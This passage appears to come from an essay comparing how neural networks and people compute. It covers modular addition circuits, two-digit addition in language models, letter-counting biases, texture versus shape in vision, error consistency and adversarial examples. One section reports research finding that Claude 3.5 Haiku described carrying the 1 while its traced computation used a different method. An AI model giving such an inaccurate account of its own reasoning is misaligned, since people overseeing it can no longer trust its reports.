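At the computational level the match can be complete, because D, the set of inputs over which a match is claimed, can include every input the network is able to receive. A computer can run all 12,769 sums in moments, and if every answer is right, there are no untested inputs left that could produce an error like the broken cash register's. Networks can very rarely be tested this completely. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. For networks that take pictures or text, a claim about the whole function always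 goes beyond what anyone has tested.

The match still holds only over D. A person who can add mod 113 can also add mod 114, or start from 200, but the network has no token for 200. Within its 113 symbols, though, the network also meets Shagrir's fuller standard of function plus reason quite well, because rotations combine exactly as numbers mod 113 do.

The two are very different at the algorithmic level. The person adds digits, carries, reaches 141 and then subtracts. The network doesn't use digits, never represents 141, and scores all 113 answers at once. Zhong and colleagues point out that people do something a little like the clock method when they count five hours on from nine. But people count steps around a single circle with the hours in order, whereas the network multiplies sines and uses four additional circles with the numbers shuffled.

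People and the network are also likely to make different mistakes. A person who forgets to subtract the modulus answers 141, which isn't among the network's possible outputs. A pizza network with some circles missing fails when a and b are nearly opposite on the remaining circles, but the column method wouldn't make those sums hard for a person. The network is therefore alien at the algorithmic level compared with the procedure people report. It is also legible, since the whole method takes a few lines of trigonometry that a patient reader could check by hand.

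### When two accounts describe one algorithm

According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up with. Retraining from new starting weights can therefore replace 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 with another set. If the algorithm is what stays the same across retraining, it includes rotation on a few circles but not the specific frequency 14. Researchers have disputed where to draw this line at greater length for a wider family of tasks.

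In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to reorder five objects form a group, since one reordering followed by another is also a reordering. Addition mod 113 is another example. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to predict the result of combining two elements of a group, and proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. The network represents each element as a matrix, which is a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices for a and b. To score a candidate answer c, it multiplies that product by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when c is the correct answer, because undoing c then exactly cancels the combination of a and b. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

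For the reorderings, one network mainly used a set of 4 × 4 matrices. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of its activity that matched the product of these matrices, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, much worse than guessing. When they instead overwrote the units with the exact matrix entries, the loss fell by 70%. But over 50 training runs, the networks settled on different sets of matrices and different numbers of sets. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general principle but that how each one applies it is somewhat arbitrary, so studying one network is not enough to understand another.

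Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), found a different algorithm for the reorderings. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Stander's team studied networks trained under identical conditions and found circuits built on cosets. A coset is a set of elements that share a certain property, such as all the reorderings that move the first object to third place. A network can identify a reordering by finding several cosets that contain it, without multiplying matrices.

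McCracken and colleagues say that this refuted the claim of one algorithm for every group. Careful researchers could understandably disagree, because the activity of a unit that marks where the first object goes exactly equals a constant plus a weighted sum of entries from the 4 × 4 matrices. Finding those entries in a network is therefore evidence for both accounts, and so is the damage from removing them.

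McCracken and colleagues then proposed a more general algorithm for modular addition, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a sum mod 12 can be computed from separate sums mod 3 and mod 4. For 9 + 5, the remainders on division by 3 are 0 and 2, which sum to 2, and the remainders on division by 4 are 1 and 1, which also sum to 2. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 on division by both 3 and 4 is 2. The numbers that leave a given remainder form a coset, and the answer is the number that the cosets share.

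A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors, so a network has to approximate. Each unit responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles, and McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. The answer is the number consistent with the units' responses at every frequency. They regard the clock and the pizza as two ways to carry out this plan, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

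Their theory also predicts how many circles, each with its own frequency, a network needs. For a modulus of 113, four frequencies chosen at random give at least an even chance that the right answer, which scores 4, leads every other answer by more than 0.4. For a modulus a thousand times larger, ten frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer, which then scores 10, leads by more than 1. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In networks of both designs, trained on moduli of widely different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly as predicted.

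The common plan applies broadly because it omits detail. It predicts roughly how many circles a network will have, but not that the pizza network will fail on nearly opposite numbers when only one of its circles is left. The clock and the pizza are different algorithms by Pylyshyn's standard of strong equivalence, which requires the same representations and steps, but they are the same algorithm at the level of detail that McCracken and colleagues chose. Neither choice is a mistake, so anyone who claims that two systems share an algorithm, including a network and a person, should specify how much detail the claim covers.

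Some of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), denying that networks learn the clock at all in ordinary training. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks, one of each, and examined the inputs to the units of a single frequency. In both networks these inputs formed the same flat disc, which is what adding two positions on a circle produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result, and the two kinds of transformer were almost indistinguishable. Another design, which kept the positions of a and b separate instead of adding them, produced a torus, a shape like the surface of a ring. The disc is a projection of the torus, so the researchers count both as versions of one representation.

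If they are right, the multiplication that Nanda and colleagues placed partly in the attention mechanism does not happen there. The account of the final steps would still hold, since the interventions on the scores did not depend on where the multiplication took place. But a shared disc doesn't by itself explain why the scores of the two published networks responded so differently to the difference between a and b. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still gives the trigonometric identities as the algorithm that researchers recovered. The comparison with people doesn't depend on which account is right, because none of the proposed algorithms resembles adding in columns and subtracting 113.

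### Several explanations of one small network

All these researchers assumed that a network has one correct explanation at a given level of detail. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network to compute exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logical operations produce this function, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively for circuits.

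They first looked for parts of the network that give all the right answers by themselves, and found 85. They then tried to interpret the units in each part as logical operations, and counted every interpretation consistent with the units' activity. There were 536 per part on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and intervened on the network's units to find ones that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate results. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and together they could be matched to the network in 159 ways.

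As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These counts overstate the disagreement in one respect, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even when they differ only in which units implement the same algorithm. Exclusive or also has only four possible inputs, so it constrains an explanation far less than addition mod 113, which has 12,769. Méloux and colleagues accept that large networks might escape the problem, but say that someone has to demonstrate it. The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms suggests that rival explanations can survive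 even with 12,769 sums to fit.

One response is to stop asking for a unique explanation and accept any that predicts a network's behaviour and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable for those who state such goals openly. They also discuss stricter tests that require an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts it leaves out. A unique answer matters more to someone who wants to know whether a network works as people do. If the human algorithm and a different one both pass an intervention test, the test has not shown which one the network uses. Researchers who report a human-like algorithm therefore need to test the most plausible alternatives on the same network.

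## Two-digit addition in a language model, compared with how people add

The small networks that learned modular addition were trained only on sums, whereas a language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, including many explanations of how to carry the one. If any network learns the school method, a language model seems a likely candidate.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model in the company's Claude series, answers 36 + 59. They found two parallel routes and no carrying. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of addition in other language models, describes such routes as a dual pathway. One route estimates that the answer is near 92. The other determines that the answer ends in 5, because the numbers being added end in 6 and 9. The model combines the two results late in the network and answers 95.

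This works without a carry because a rough estimate and an exact last digit are enough to fix a number. As long as the estimate is off by less than 5, the right answer is the nearest number with the right last digit. From 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. An estimate of 89 would have been too far out, because 85 is then nearer than 95, and the answer would have been wrong by exactly ten. (The real network also has a route of intermediate precision, so this is a simplification.)

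### Tracing the pathways

Because individual units are hard to interpret, the Anthropic team trained a replacement for the model's layers that do not move information between tokens. The replacement imitates those layers with 30 million features, of which only about 235 are active on a typical token. For a given prompt, the researchers could then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer. To learn what the arithmetic features represented, they recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

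In the middle of the graph are features that work like entries in an addition table. One is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. There is a mathematical reason for a network to need such features. A unit adds up what it receives from each number, so its total for a and b has the form t(a, b) = u(a) + v(b), plus a constant. It follows that

t(1, 4) + t(2, 3) = t(1, 3) + t(2, 4).

Suppose a unit adds one contribution from each of two numbers and is active when the total is positive. If it detects sums of 5, it must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both totals are positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them is positive too, and the unit also responds to that pair. No such unit can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The network has to detect particular pairs first, so the implementation narrows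 the choice of algorithm.

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activity of chosen features. Reversing the feature for the 6 in 36 shut down the last-digit route and left the estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the feature for the 9 in 59 gave 91, although the same reasoning would suggest 92. The researchers warned against reading much into the exact digits. Reversing the features for the rough size of the two numbers disrupted the estimate but not the last digit.

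The 6-and-9 feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model must predict the year of publication. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model evidently uses this step wherever it is useful, which counts against the idea that it memorised the answers to sums like 36 + 59 one by one.

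These experiments give good evidence for two separable routes and weaker evidence for the connections within them. The replacement model reproduced Haiku's internal activity with an error of about 22%, and even a perfect match could come from a different computation. The graphs also don't explain how the model determines which tokens to attend to. The interventions mostly changed whole groups of features, which the researchers had sorted by hand, so they tested the account only coarsely.

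### A helix and a bag of heuristics

Two other teams looked at smaller models whose weights anyone can download. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B represent numbers. They found that nine quantities capture most of what the models use when they add. One is the number a itself, which places it on a line. The other eight are

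cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

which place it on four circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

Each circle represents a different property of the number. On the circle with T = 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position. The circle with T = 2 separates odd from even, and the one with T = 100 gives a rough position between 0 and 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as in the clock method for modular addition. On the T = 10 circle, for example, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 5.

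To test the helix, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activity at that number with the helix values for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The score rose by 7.21 with the helix values, 8.34 when they copied all the activity, and 6.13 with a general-purpose summary that also used nine quantities. Deleting the helix did about as much damage as deleting everything the layer held about the number.

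The evidence on the steps is less complete. Layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the layers combine the helices for the two numbers being added into one. The sum's helix mattered less in Llama 3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, which got 98.0% of the sums right against 80.5% for GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama also uses other methods.

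Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied individual units in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two models of the Llama 3 family, and reached a different conclusion. In Llama 3-8B, about 200 units in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and most of these units follow a simple rule. For example, one is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a last digit, or to whether a number is even. No single rule determines the answer, but many of them each add a little to the right answer's score.

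Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to a rule of this kind. When they switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on the sums that rule covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other sums fell less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They concede that people devised the categories of rule, and that the models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might add differently.

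In all three accounts, attention brings the two numbers together at the end of the prompt, and the ordinary layers then combine information about rough size with repeating properties such as the last digit. The accounts disagree about whether this amounts to an algorithm, partly because of what the word is taken to mean. An untidy set of rules still counts as an algorithm in Marr's sense, but Nikankin and colleagues reserve the word for a procedure that works on every input.

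There is also a factual disagreement about how much of the method the helix explains. If it explained everything, every important unit would read positions on the helix's circles and line. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important units with values calculated from helices, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. In Haiku, the Anthropic team found features for sums beginning with 9 or with 95, which do not fit on circles of these sizes. The helix seems to be a large part of the method, with something like the heuristics making up the rest.

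### Looking for the carry

The models' mistakes can also be used to check for carrying. Among GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Forgetting a carry gives an answer that is ten too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's ten-too-low errors were no more likely than its other errors to occur on those sums. Their explanation is that the final layers raise the scores of every tenth number together, so numbers ten away from the correct answer score almost as high as it does. An estimate of the sum that is too far off would produce the same pattern.

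*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests directly for a carry, and its results show how easily such a test can mislead. The researchers copied internal activity from one sum into another to see whether the carry came with it. Suppose the model is working on 36 + 59, and they copy in activity from 36 + 51, which needs no carry. The answer should become 85 if the copied activity represents the carry, but also if it represents the tens digit of the other answer, 87. Activity from 21 + 12 would tell the two apart, since copying the carry would still give 85 but copying the tens digit would give 35. The researchers at first appeared to have found a carry in the middle layers, but the test failed completely when they used randomly chosen sums, which break the link between the carry and the tens digit.

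Other studies find mechanisms closer to the column addition taught in school. *Modular Arithmetic* presents evidence, from interventions on a wide range of models, that different groups of units produce different digits of an answer. It argues that arithmetic in these models is more structured than a bag of heuristics. Working digit by digit resembles column addition, but these groups work independently, whereas in column addition each column can only be finished after the one to its right. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which follows longer sums layer by layer through Llama 3-8B, cites earlier reports of components that pass carries along in models of about seven billion weights. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the field still has no unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

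All of this concerns answers that a model gives immediately. A model can also write out the column method line by line, with each line becoming part of the input for the next. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests whether the model relies on the carry it has written. It uses four-digit sums, changing the carry that enters a column while holding the rest of the arithmetic fixed.

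### The model's explanation and people's explanations

After Haiku answered 95, the Anthropic researchers asked how it got there. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again for this conversation and found the same estimate and last-digit features as before, so the model had not used the method it described.

The researchers attribute this to training. The model learnt to explain sums by predicting the explanations that people write, but it learnt to do sums through whatever weight changes reduced its error. Nothing required its explanation to match its method. The explanation is worded as a person would word it, but it would be poor evidence of a human-like algorithm even if it were true.

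People's explanations can go wrong similarly. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples in a 1977 paper. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all rejected the idea when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by what would plausibly cause it, using theories shared within their culture, rather than by observing what went on in their minds. Haiku's explanation of addition also came from an account that people share.

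The mismatch between Haiku's explanation and its computation does not by itself make it unlike a person. But people can probably report carrying more reliably than their reasons for choosing a pair of stockings. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to this line of research in 1980, arguing that people can accurately report what they are holding in mind at the time. Someone who adds in columns without paper has to hold the carried 1 in mind while adding the tens, and can report it. The researchers found no carried 1 for Haiku to report, although they checked only one sum in one model.

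### How far this is from a skilled adult

Haiku's method is alien at the algorithmic level compared with the procedure people report. It has no carry step and does not finish the ones before starting the tens. The one clear overlap is the stored table of single-digit sums, which children also learn.

The comparison changes when it uses the processes that psychologists infer. Practised adults retrieve many single-digit sums from memory. They are slower and less accurate on large sums such as 8 + 9 than on small ones such as 2 + 3, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. They also seem to use approximate magnitude. They reject 6 + 9 = 27 faster than 6 + 9 = 17, presumably because 27 is obviously too big. They also reject a wrong answer faster if it is even when it should be odd, which suggests that they check parity as well as calculating.

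Stored facts, approximate size and parity all have counterparts in the network studies, but the network combines them differently. The findings on size and parity come mostly from tasks in which people judge a supplied answer, while the network uses the same kinds of information to produce one. Adults who add 36 and 59 in their heads tend to work in stages, remembering the intermediate results. They may add 60 to 36 and subtract 1, or add 30 and 50 and then 6 and 9. Haiku runs its routes in parallel in a single pass through its layers.

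Similar errors can have different causes. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models they studied did worse with larger numbers, which resembles the problem-size effect in people. They attribute this in GPT-J to a general bias towards smaller answers. Psychologists usually explain the human effect by weaker memories for large sums, which people practise less, or by a greater need to count or break the sum into parts.

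None of these network studies tested people on the same problems. A useful experiment would compare a model's errors with those of adults adding pairs of two-digit numbers under time pressure. If the adults' answers were ten too low mainly when the last digits required a carry, but the model made this error just as often on other sums, the two would be using different steps, even if their methods had similar components.

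In 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a patient with severe brain damage who could not reliably work out 2 + 2 but knew that the answer could not be 9. He could still judge approximate size after losing exact calculation, much as Haiku could still estimate a sum after researchers disabled its calculation of the last digit. Both systems appear to divide the work between exact and approximate processes. Whether the steps within each process are also similar remains an open question, and comparing them would require recordings from brains and networks working on the same sums.

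The network's method is therefore much more alien when compared with school arithmetic than when compared with what skilled adults do. Someone who compares it only with the textbook method will overstate how strange it is.

### Counting 29 letters and counting 30

Language models differ more clearly from people at the computational level. The letter-counting tests mentioned earlier come from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), in which R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues checked whether the models favour answers that are likely as text.

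Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. People write the number 30 more often than 29. GPT-4 also decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the messages were likely sentences and 13% of the time when they were unlikely strings of words.

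McCoy and colleagues derive the effect from Bayes' rule, by which a good predictor weighs the evidence in the prompt against how common each continuation is. Suppose that a model's rough count of the letters favours 29 over 30 by three to one, but that 30 is ten times as common in text. The odds are then

(1/3) × 10 = 10/3

in favour of 30, and the model gives the wrong answer. For a system whose job is to predict text from imperfect evidence, this is a reasonable way to guess. For someone who wants to know how many letters are in the list, it is a mistake, because the popularity of the number 30 has no bearing on the question.

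People also do this to some extent, favouring round numbers when they estimate a crowd or give their age from memory. But an adult who counts the letters one at a time should count 29 about as accurately as 30. Training on text biased GPT-4 towards 30, while counting letters one at a time gives the adult no reason to favour it.

This difference would remain even if the model and people used similar algorithms for addition. It should also lead to different mistakes. Combining an estimate with a last digit should produce answers that are off by a multiple of ten, whereas a pull towards common text should bias errors towards the answers people write most often. A single model may well make both kinds of mistake.

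The GPT-4 figures are historical and don't show what later models can count. *Embers of Autoregression* describes it as remarkable that systems built to predict words could decode a cipher at all, and it was not meant as an attack on language models. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the tests on o1, a model that OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. o1 did substantially better than its predecessors on many of the tasks but still showed the same qualitative patterns. The researchers had thought this possible because o1's training probably included next-word prediction as well as practice in reasoning.

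## Image recognition: the same labels, partly shared features, different errors

Image recognition differs from counting letters in that people, rather than arithmetic, decide which answer is right. A photograph belongs in the category "cat" because people say it shows a cat. A network that labels every photograph in a test correctly therefore matches people on that test by definition, and the best networks have come close for years. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reports an accuracy of about 96% for both people and standard networks on ordinary photographs in 16 everyday categories.

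A network and a person can be equally accurate without computing the same function. If each labels 90% of pictures correctly, they can still disagree about as many as 20% of them, because their mistakes may fall on different pictures. Ordinary photographs are also a tiny part of what a network can receive as input, so researchers have tested networks and people on other kinds of pictures, which the two often label differently.

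### Texture against shape

The standard design for image recognition in the 2010s was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small grids of weights at every position in a picture. Many researchers thought CNNs recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures whose shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these with software that repaints one picture in the style of another. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks could recognise separately. After reading that there was no right or wrong answer, people saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories.

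The score counts only the answers that fit one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Most people still see the cat with elephant skin as a cat, while ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant.

The training task helps explain the difference. All four networks learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and a network can do well on ImageNet without using whole shapes. A version of ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label in its top five 70% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When the restricted network was trained and tested on these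 pictures, its score fell to 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%. So the bias toward texture came largely from the data. It suited the task of labeling ImageNet photographs, whereas people also use vision to pick things up and avoid walking into them.

Later networks are closer to people on this test. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a very large network. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports about 60% to 66% for CLIP-type networks, which learn to match pictures with captions. The score of one such network fell from 59.8% to 32.1% after further training on ImageNet, which again suggests that the training task matters a great deal.

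In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute what the original test measured. The "texture" in the pictures often included bits of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy and people kept 98%. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the tiles, which preserves texture but destroys local shape, ResNet-50 kept only 28% and people 76%. A network that relied mainly on texture should have kept much more of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures.

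However, the shuffling was more severe than the smoothing. By the team's measures, the shuffling leaves less than a fifth of a picture's shape, while this kind of smoothing leaves about half of its texture. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that ResNet-50 differs from people than for the claim that it depends more on shape than on texture. A CLIP network almost matched people under every change, keeping 76% of its accuracy on the shuffled tiles. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that the original test shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, and that a network may represent shape in its middle layers even when texture determines its answer.

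### Errors on the same pictures

A more general test checks whether people and networks get the same pictures wrong. Two accurate observers will agree on most pictures anyway, so the test has to allow for chance. If their accuracies are p and q and their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right with probability pq and both wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Therefore

expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

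and error consistency is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two observers each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly. The agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If five of each observer's ten errors fall on the same pictures, both are right on 85 pictures and both are wrong on 5. Their observed agreement is then 0.90, and κ = 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. κ would be 1 if they shared all ten errors and 0 if they shared only one, as chance predicts.

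In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate observers as the proportion of answers one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the same agreement. A κ of 0.44 corresponds to copying 44% of the answers.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. If all these observers were 90% accurate, two people would share about four in ten of their errors, while a person and ResNet-50 would share fewer than two in ten. The CNNs agreed with one another more than people did, with κ reaching 0.793 for two networks of different designs.

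Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies, meaning different algorithms. They accept that shared errors would not prove a shared algorithm, but two systems with the same algorithm ought to make similar errors. However, κ between two people is only 0.331, and few would conclude that the two see by different algorithms, because lapses of attention and differences in experience can also make their errors differ. The evidence that CNNs use a different algorithm is therefore the gap between 0.331 and the κ of 0.068 between CNNs and people.

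Differences in accuracy can also produce part of such a gap. Suppose one observer is 75% accurate and another is 95% accurate, and the second makes only mistakes that the first also makes. Their observed agreement is 0.80 and their expected agreement is 0.725, so κ is only 0.27, although no greater overlap is possible. Klein and colleagues point out that many published comparisons paired people with networks of very different accuracy. They also found that scores from a few hundred pictures are imprecise. With 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference that earlier work found between people and machines. In their reanalysis, the general gap between people and networks remained, but many of the reported differences between networks were not statistically significant.

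The gap has since narrowed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that networks trained on much larger datasets made errors more like people's, but people's errors still resembled each other's more closely. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests networks on heavily distorted pictures, reports κ between 0.15 and 0.45.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including commercial ones that answer in words, on 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people. Only four of those, all commercial, were as consistent with people as people were with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score. The other 30 typically reached about three-quarters of the human level, and their greater accuracy may account for some of the shortfall. With so few pictures, the ranking of individual models means little,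 but the result does show that a network can make human-like errors on this task. The models' rankings for resemblance to people agreed only weakly across three tasks, which tested them on silhouettes, on colours and on which of three objects was the odd one out.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The adversarial images that Doomimir cited, also called adversarial examples, contain changes that people can hardly notice but that make a network give the wrong label. Many researchers regarded them as bugs in the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many of them come from patterns that do predict the label.

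Their definition of a feature is any number φ(x) computed from a picture x. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

the average of y · φ(x) is greater than 0,

which means that it tends to point towards the right label. It is robust if it still does so after an opponent has made the most damaging small change δ allowed to each picture:

the average of the lowest value of y · φ(x + δ) is greater than 0.

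A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Fur or ears might be robust features of a cat. A faint pattern across thousands of pixels could predict "cat" equally well in photographs, but a tiny change to the pixels could reverse it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks use such patterns by building a training set that looks wrongly labelled. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, and changed it slightly so that an ordinary network labelled it "cat" but a person still plainly saw a dog. They then added it to the new training set with the label "cat". They did this for every picture, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

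In one version they chose each wrong label at random. The new network got 63.3% of the test photographs right on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained normally got 95.3%. In another version they used a fixed scheme in which, for example, every dog was labeled a cat. A network that learned from the visible content of those pictures would call every dog a cat and get everything wrong, but the new network got 43.7% right. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the new network got 87.9% right with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed scheme.

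The new network could only have learned the correct categories from the small changes, so those changes must carry information about real cats and dogs. In ordinary photographs, the visible and invisible patterns support the same label, so testing a network on them cannot reveal which patterns it uses. In the earlier notation, the network's f(x) and people's h(x) are usually equal for a photograph x, but for a well-chosen δ, people give the same answer to x + δ as to x and the network does not. The training objective rewarded the network for predicting labels and did not favour h. A faint pattern of pixels can help predict a label as well as the animal's ears can.

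Ilyas and colleagues infer that as long as a network relies on such features, people cannot expect explanations of it that are both meaningful to humans and faithful to the network. That is too strong as a general rule, since the circles networks use for modular addition are unfamiliar but people can still understand them. It describes image recognition fairly so far, because nobody has a short description of these patterns.

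They acknowledge that their explanation does not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are much less useful to networks that learn without labels. These features may therefore depend on the training method as well as on the photographs.

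### Different pictures, the same activity

An adversarial example looks the same as the original image to people, but a network classifies it differently. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for inputs that a network treats as the same but people perceive as different. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that people can't tell apart. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a natural picture or sound.

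To make a model metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activations for a photograph at a chosen layer. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until the activations at that layer were almost the same. Because later layers receive information only from earlier ones, their activations matched too, as did the label. The researchers then asked people which of 16 categories the new picture belonged to. If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore, such as a change of lighting, people should still have recognised the object.

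Metamers from the early layers looked much like the original photographs. Those from the late layers mostly looked like noise, and people's answers were close to chance, about 6% correct. This held for all ten standard vision networks in the first experiments. Networks that had learned without labels gave similar results, and late-layer metamers from two networks for recognising spoken words sounded like noise. Training on the repainted ImageNet pictures, which makes a network prefer shape, didn't help. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than photographs.

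Unlike a test of outputs alone, the method shows where in a network the difference arises. In these networks, the late layers discard information that people need to recognise the object. Other networks usually could not recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers either, so much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Adversarial examples, by contrast, often fool networks other than the one they were designed for. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to networks learning the same non-robust features. Networks seem to have more in common in what they respond to than in what they ignore.

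Individual people might also have peculiar blind spots, but nobody can check by the same method, because it requires recording and controlling activity throughout a brain. Feather and colleagues think the comparison is still evidence against the networks, because changes in training and design removed some of their peculiarities, so a recognition system doesn't need them. They also note that passing the test would be little evidence that a network works like a person, since a system that copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers.

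### Curves and blurred backgrounds

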